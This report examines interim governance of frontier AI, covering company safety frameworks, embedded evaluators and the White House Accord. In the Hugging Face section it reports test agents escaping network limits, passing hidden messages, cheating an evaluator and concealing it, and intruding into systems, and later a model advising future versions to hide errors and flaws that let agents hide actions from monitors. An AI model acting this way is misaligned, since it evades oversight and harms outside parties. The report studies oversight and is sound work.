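# Interim governance of frontier AI: arrangements between company self-governance and shared oversight

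## Company self-governance, shared oversight and the period between them

Interim governance of frontier AI consists of arrangements that move some checking or authority away from the companies that build the most capable AI systems before any public body has established power over all those companies. Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. At the end of 2026, these companies still mostly decide for themselves whether a system is safe enough to train, use internally or release.

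The interim is the period between company self-governance and shared oversight. Under self-governance, a company writes its own safety rules, judges its own compliance and can change the rules alone. Shared oversight is a lasting regime in which bodies outside the companies set rules for all frontier developers, check compliance and can enforce them. An interim arrangement moves some checking or authority outside the company before shared oversight exists. These arrangements range in strength from an outside reviewer who reads a company's risk assessment to a contract that lets an outsider halt a training run.

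Outside evaluators can take on the checking of frontier AI without gaining the authority to stop it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and argue that no structure connects them today. Companies build and decide, evaluators can look and warn, and governments can regulate only inside their own borders.

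### How a safety framework works

AI companies set out how they govern themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link levels of model capability to required safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

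The drafters had to write rules for dangers that did not exist yet. Anthropic (2026), in a post looking back on the policy, describes its solution as "if-then" commitments: if a model passes a stated level of capability, then the company must have a stated set of safeguards in place.

Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. A model counted as notably more capable if effective compute (a measure combining raw computation with gains in algorithmic efficiency) had risen fourfold or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If so, staff mapped the ways people could do serious harm with the model, tested it without the safety training that might hide its abilities, and forecast how far later improvements would raise the results. Unless Anthropic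 could show that the model was well below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed that threshold.

One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make or obtain, and then use, a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Crossing it triggered AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which consisted of a deployment standard against persistent misuse and a security standard against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. If Anthropic could not meet ASL-3 at once, it would use equally strong interim measures. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights. Anthropic also promised to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model still in training matched or exceeded one that required ASL-3 security.

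Anthropic's chief executive and the employee designated as its Responsible Scaling Officer made these determinations. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The framework did change Anthropic's behaviour. The company activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 and says the policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. That same month, version 2.2 of the policy removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came far more from large numbers of users getting round the filters than from a few employees able to steal a model. That may well be sound, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree before it changed the rule.

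### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 and dropped the pledge to pause. Earlier versions had presented the whole document as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the industry. The commitments still include maintaining ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves is now a recommendation.

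Anthropic mainly argues that developers face a collective action problem. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The thresholds had also worked less well than the company hoped. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials finished. Some of the safeguards at higher levels also looked impossible for any company to achieve without government help.

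Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July, still commits the company to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such an argument. It will then match their safeguards before proceeding. Neither situation covers the case central to the collective action argument, in which several developers are close in capability and at least one is careless. Anthropic says that it remains free to pause in that case and "would strongly consider" it.

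Anthropic also decides whether the trigger has been met. A model counts as highly capable if the company concludes that it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or that automated research has probably doubled the overall pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors keep the overall pace steady.

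The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave up less than the headlines suggested, because the old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that had let Anthropic loosen its own rules in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival. The second version widened this exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that readers could easily take the policy for an irrevocable commitment, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if other developers did not follow. Under the new version, it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

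In exchange, Anthropic added a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers some models in internal use as well as released ones. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the revision but came to accept it because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would not have kept. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. They also worry that other companies will retreat from their commitments as Anthropic did, but without adopting its disclosure practices.

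### What shared oversight could consist of

Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes four institutions that could do this, all based on control of computing power. Very large training runs need huge data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each export-controlled dual-use nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

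Governments would start with domestic regulation, applying extra scrutiny to any training run above a threshold of computation, which several had set or proposed at around 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies' duties would grow in steps. Notice of a planned run could become a mandatory risk assessment and eventually a requirement for approval. Security disclosures could become binding standards, and reports on data centres could lead to audits and inspections. A regulator could eventually use the safety tests that companies share with the government to decide whether to permit a release. A company that refused to take part would lose the right to accumulate the chips.

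An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise and monitor these national regimes. It would also promote research and share benefits, to give countries a reason to join besides fear. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation among national AI safety institutes, and data centre inspections to come late in that process.

A Secure Chips Agreement would pressure states to adopt a domestic regime certified by the agency, because states without one could not import advanced chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty applies similar pressure for nuclear material. Enforcing the agreement would require knowing where the chips are, first through a registry with a unique identifier for each chip, then through records of custody and random audits, and later through security features built into the hardware.

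The fourth institution is a US-led partnership between allied governments and companies that would carry out frontier training at a few heavily secured facilities. It would begin with a pilot and gradually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield argues that such a project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single company or state. Unlike the other three institutions, the partnership would build the technology as well as govern it, and would itself still need oversight.

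Belfield thinks the full set could take years or decades, and says the case weakens considerably if progress stops depending on ever larger concentrations of computing power. A new government can also reverse early steps towards shared oversight. Belfield's paper treats US reporting duties for large training runs as an existing foundation, but the Trump administration rescinded the executive order behind them, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recounts.

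### Five questions for comparing arrangements

This report uses the same five questions to compare arrangements as different as a voluntary accord and a licensing law, with pure self-governance as the baseline.

| Question | What it asks | Answer under pure self-governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees? | Who has access to models, test results and internal records, before release as well as after | Company staff; others see what the company publishes |
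| Who judges? | Who decides whether the evidence of safety is good enough | Company executives |
| Who pays? | Who funds the checking, and who bears the cost of delay | The company, on both counts |
| Who can stop? | Who can halt a training run, an internal use or a release | The company alone |
| Who can leave? | Who can withdraw or rewrite the terms, and at what cost | The company, at the cost of its reputation |

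Real frameworks differ from the baseline in small ways, mostly in who can see the company's risk assessments. Under Anthropic's current policy, at least 200 employees read each Risk Report unredacted, and an outside firm checks roughly once a year whether the company followed its own procedures. Outside review of a report's substance is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and is heavily redacted, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticism. They have 30 days to comment on a report that the chief executive has already approved, so their comments can arrive after the decision.

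A company that pays for its own delays has a financial reason to judge that a threshold has not quite been crossed. Williams and Freund note that the old policy had this flaw, because declaring a threshold crossed could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The pressure has since grown, as Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a first-day valuation of $2 trillion, which later settled at around $1.3 trillion.

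In spring 2026, Anthropic chose not to widely release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It instead gave access to a small group of critical-infrastructure providers so that they could repair their systems first. Just Security judges the choice reasonable and notes that no regulator could have required it or prevented a wide release.

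Anthropic can leave a commitment by changing the policy. Its executives propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting the trust. The company only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect. Version 3.0 was adopted this way.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out long sequences of actions with little supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise the events from a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got past network restrictions, passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of both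 companies' systems. No person directed the individual steps.

OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. When the company wiped the agents' message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its test transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* says that Google and Meta have also reported models taking forbidden or unforeseen actions in tests, and that none of the intrusions had serious consequences.

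The incident strengthened the case for outside checks because it happened before release, when outsiders see least, and harmed a company that had no part in OpenAI's decisions. A regulator that gets involved only when a developer wants to put a model on the market, as Just Security had proposed a few months earlier, would have had no reason to look. It is less clear whether outsiders would have done better. In its own monitoring, OpenAI missed the meaning of a warning for about two months, but an independent evaluator might also have misread the same traffic in May. The UN panel concluded more generally that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems.

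By late September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both said publicly that AI development should slow. They had also promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's.

### Where authority lay in early December 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that those evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by November. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and leading companies, encourages similar steps elsewhere. Binding law did not go as far. California's statute was in force and New York's was due to take effect in January 2027, but both centre on disclosure and neither lets a regulator halt a release. EU law leaves companies to decide how much risk reduction is enough.

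Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, proposes federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and a paced frontier. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy behind it. Anthropic hopes to lead by example from the front of the field, and he objects that this pushes rivals to develop AI faster as well as more safely.

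In the meantime, Anthropic acted on its own authority. It paused the general release of new advanced models, moved the early training of its next model from November to January, and adopted a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. According to Scripps News, Amodei said no particular safety problem prompted the six-week delay. In January the company will review its progress and extend the delay if it is not satisfied.

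## Independent evaluators working inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a frontier developer but answer to a separate organisation. They can study a model during training and internal use, and compare the company's statements about risk with its records. If they discover a serious problem, they can only report it, unless a contract also gives them authority to halt work.

Outside testing began on a smaller scale. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models before release, and for GPT-5 they examined abilities such as deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. These testers report how a model performed, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that an embedded evaluator can also investigate the decisions behind the model's behaviour.

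METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, went further by assessing whole companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), developers shared their most capable internal models, along with the raw text in which the models reason before answering, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each developer a private report, and the developers approved which confidential facts it could include in the public report.

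A pilot at OpenAI then put evaluators on site. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers, who were always escorted and used devices that never left the premises, saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

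### How an embedded evaluation works

OpenAI's later pilot with Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive the people overseeing them, has a more developed design. OpenAI appointed Apollo, which will send six people to work inside the company for four months. Apollo's own conflict-of-interest rules bar anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from the team evaluating it.

The contract limits the work to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets, results from training runs, and permission to query checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold data merely because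 it is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo can speak to, though Apollo may suggest names.

Apollo will then test four claims about subversion, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Testing specific claims requires both sides to agree in advance on what the evidence should establish, whereas a general review of "safety" could end with a favourable impression that nobody can prove wrong.

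*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's summary of the terms of its arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI responds to Apollo's findings before Apollo publishes them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

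A stricter rule covers conversations with staff. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team kept a faulty scoring rule because replacing it would have delayed a training run. If no document confirms this, OpenAI can block publication of the finding by declining to attest. Apollo may then state that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

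Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will describe the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess.

### Testing one claim

The claim that training did not reward subversion concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score, or reward. If a model scores higher by concealing a failed test than by admitting it, training teaches it to conceal failures, even though nobody intended this.

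OpenAI has reported that, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator could start with episodes like these, search the training records for similar ones, and compare the rewards they received with those for honest attempts at the same tasks. The evaluator could then query successive checkpoints to see whether the behaviour became more common during training.

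The claim would be false if concealment consistently earned higher rewards. It would also be false if the scoring for even one type of task reliably favoured deception, even if the model had not yet learned to exploit it, because the claim is about the incentive rather than its effect. A subversive episode that earned no extra reward would not falsify the claim, but if it happened during internal use, it would count against the separate claim about internal use.

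Confirming the claim is much harder, because finding no rewarded deception means little if the search would have missed it. The evaluator recognises deceptive episodes by reading the model's reasoning, so a favourable result on training incentives depends partly on whether subversive reasoning would be detectable. If Apollo rejects the detectability claim, its favourable findings on the other three claims become much weaker evidence.

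Apollo Research adds that a deceptive model that can recognise a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have "white-box" access, which lets them examine and alter the model's internal workings as well as read its answers.

Redwood Research describes two ways to check whether alignment tests would have caught a misaligned model. Evaluators can measure whether the actual model can fool the tests, or plant bad behaviour in similar models and see if the tests find it. Redwood concludes that neither method, as researchers currently apply it, gives strong evidence that the tests would catch a misaligned model. An honest report on Apollo's first claim would therefore have to state what kinds of rewarded deception Apollo's search could have found, as well as what it found.

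### Standards for access and independence

On 18 September 2026, six days after Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and staff of METR and of Transluce, a nonprofit that researches AI behaviour. All signed in a personal capacity. The forum is an industry group for evaluators, so some signatories were setting terms for their own work.

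The letter sets five conditions. Evaluators should be independent, meaning that no frontier developer owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes any payment depend on their findings. Developers should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak directly to the company's board. The company could redact only for a limited time and only to protect specific interests, such as security and customers' information.

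The signatories also want protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. Finally, they want evaluators to have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. The independence condition allows a developer to pay for its own evaluation, provided the fee does not depend on the result.

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a fuller system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

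Auditors would see model internals, training processes, and records of how the company allocates computing power and makes decisions, and they would interview staff. A company could show its most sensitive material to a few auditors on site, under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues rate the confidence an audit provides on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the audit can support | Feasibility |
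|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of company-level risk, with more confidential access and less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Greater confidence, with auditors taking fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
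| AAL-4 | Enough confidence to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Apollo's pilot offers deeper access than ordinary testing, but it still depends on OpenAI to select staff and attest to what they say. It seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, which can happen within days. An embedded evaluator is more likely to notice such a change than an auditor who visits once a year.

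### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

Dario Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September as the first step of his three-step plan to slow frontier AI development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match him. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that during negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open. METR published its own proposal on 14 October, asking for private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about redactions.

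Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for competitors, but it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team's work from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

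Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the withheld information. Anthropic gives other evaluators less independence. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms differ considerably between the four agreements, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treats this as a weakness in itself. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

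| Developer and evaluator | Scope | Access | Publication | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Close to that of internal risk teams, with three excluded categories | No company veto; METR can contest redactions publicly | NDTV |
| Anthropic: SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Lowest of three tiers | Needs Anthropic's approval | NDTV |
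| Anthropic: Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and model intentions | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's | NDTV |
| OpenAI: Apollo | Four claims about subversion | Agreed models, periods and staff | Two reports, with redactions | Mowshowitz |
| OpenAI: METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment of monitoring | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records for that run | OpenAI says reports will follow | Mowshowitz, ITPro |
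| OpenAI: Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | OpenAI says reports will follow | ITPro, Mother Jones |
| OpenAI: Goodfire, an AI research company | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings | ITPro, Mother Jones |

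Apollo's work is set to last four months, and METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run. OpenAI calls all four agreements a first phase. NDTV mentions no end date for METR's work at Anthropic.

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily and because he thinks the four evaluators are good choices. But he argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, which includes independent assessment of safety controls, and did not mention Altman's promise. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the company has met the accord. He takes the omission as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from the stronger promise, and hopes the pilot will lead the company back to it.

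The terms of these arrangements support his view. METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

Evaluators also can't talk to staff as freely as employees can. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on interviews by the US broadcaster NPR, describes a list of approved employees and says evaluators must first involve OpenAI's management to have a substantive conversation with anyone else. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objects that evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, where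 staff may voice concerns informally.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations, and said it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Apollo, too, calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

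OpenAI already had METR's proposal, and Anthropic had granted METR far wider access a month earlier, so the lack of an agreed standard does not explain much of the gap. A better defence is that OpenAI admitted four organisations at once and may have needed tighter limits on each. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within its assigned training run. But OpenAI can end Apollo's access without breaking any agreement by letting the four months run out.

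### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they accused the company of using pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI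 accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI gave a different account on 9 October, in a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full. The company said an investigation found that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denied ever dismissing anyone, including them, for raising concerns. It declined to discuss the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

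The published statements are not enough to determine who is right. Both accounts could describe the same conduct if the information that OpenAI considers mishandled went to evaluators, which OpenAI's statement does not rule out. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed with METR the following month, though on narrower terms than METR wanted.

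Whatever their cause, the dismissals may make embedded evaluation harder. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. Evaluators need employees to tell them where to look, especially when the contract restricts which records they can see. In its letter, the forum asks for candid conversations with staff and protection for evaluators against retaliation, but its minimum conditions do not include protection for employees who talk to evaluators.

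### Who pays the evaluators

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no payment from the companies it assesses. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided it with access and tokens, the units in which developers measure and sell use of their models. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR raised $71 million in six months and also refuses donations from employees of the AI companies it evaluates. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and organisations connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good.

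Critics question METR's independence on other grounds. Some of its staff used to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised its ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. METR also depends on developers for access, which a company can withdraw more easily than a foundation can cancel a grant.

These ties do not seem to have stopped METR from criticising its hosts. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR judged that a staff survey on the use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems with its sample size, questions and framing. Anthropic gave METR its widest access five months later.

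Accenture's position is more awkward. Anthropic named the consulting firm its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work, and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but the partnership appears to breach the forum's condition against other significant commercial business. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that critics see a parallel with conflicts of interest in accounting, of which Enron's auditor is the best-known case.

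It is less clear what Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire receive for their work at OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One possibility is for all developers to pay into a pooled fund, with a separate body appointing the evaluators. A developer then couldn't punish a critical evaluator by hiring another. If the pool were voluntary, however, a developer could still refuse access or stop contributing, and it would have the most reason to do so when it had the most to hide.

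### Capacity and the limits of evaluation

Evaluators are short of staff as well as money. METR has six people at Anthropic and two assessments planned at OpenAI, where Apollo is sending a team of six. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model", in an article that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

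A small team of evaluators can quickly have more work than it can handle. In the Hugging Face investigation, three outside researchers had six days on site and too much material to read, so they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their warning that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A larger team would have helped, but he also said the field lacked good methods for understanding many AI agents working together.

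Testing agents is also expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that several agents each cost tens of thousands of dollars in credits to run through a single benchmark, ExploitBench. Evaluators also have to inspect every step an agent takes, because the agent may have reached the right answer by a forbidden shortcut. The expense makes free tokens from developers valuable, and makes evaluators more dependent on those developers.

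Even a well-funded evaluator can say little about conditions it did not test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond a test's specific settings (KPBS, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). In the same report, Anka Reuel of Stanford University says accuracy gets worse as evaluators move from a single model to a system and then to many interacting agents. Each step adds sources of variation. The companies do not dispute the general problem. Anthropic's own testing advice, summarised in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Results can change with details as small as the order of answer options.

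Evaluators can also cause incidents. Irregular, a company that runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers, gave an OpenAI model a test environment that both companies thought was sealed off from the internet. It was connected, and the test's fictional target shared its name with a real website, which the model attacked. Irregular traced the incidents its customers publicly disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that evaluators should keep a record of each test's exact configuration, so that a customer can find out months later whether a newly discovered fault affected its results.

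## Voluntary accords between companies and governments

In a voluntary accord, several companies promise a government that they will meet the same minimum standards, whereas each agreement with an embedded evaluator covers a single developer on terms that the developer negotiated. The accord creates no legal duties, so a signatory can break it without legal penalty.

The main current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives from six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

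### How a promise without legal force can change behaviour

A public promise gives outsiders something definite to check. A company can argue with a journalist about whether it tests its models enough, but it has less room to argue about whether it hired an outside auditor as promised. Employees who want more testing can also point to the commitment their chief executive signed.

A common minimum makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because a company that pays for safeguards knows its rivals have promised to do the same. How much this reassures a company depends on how much it can see of its rivals' practices. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which could help them compare practices and raise the minimum as models improve. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that these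 meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

Trump expects reputation and pressure from rivals to enforce the Accord. He called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). But rivals can only police conduct they can see, and they may not want to draw attention to a failing they share, such as models that take unauthorised actions in tests.

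Companies may also keep their voluntary promises in order to avoid a stricter law. The threat of a federal law is weak. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. State laws are a more credible threat, and Illinois has already legislated for safety audits.

### The four layers of the White House Accord

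The Accord asks each company to set up four layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reproduces most of the Accord's text.

The first layer consists of "robust internal controls" that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The Accord does not define "robust" or specify what level of capability requires a company to act, or how it must respond. The clause on hacking addresses incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but it promises a result that developers have recently failed to achieve.

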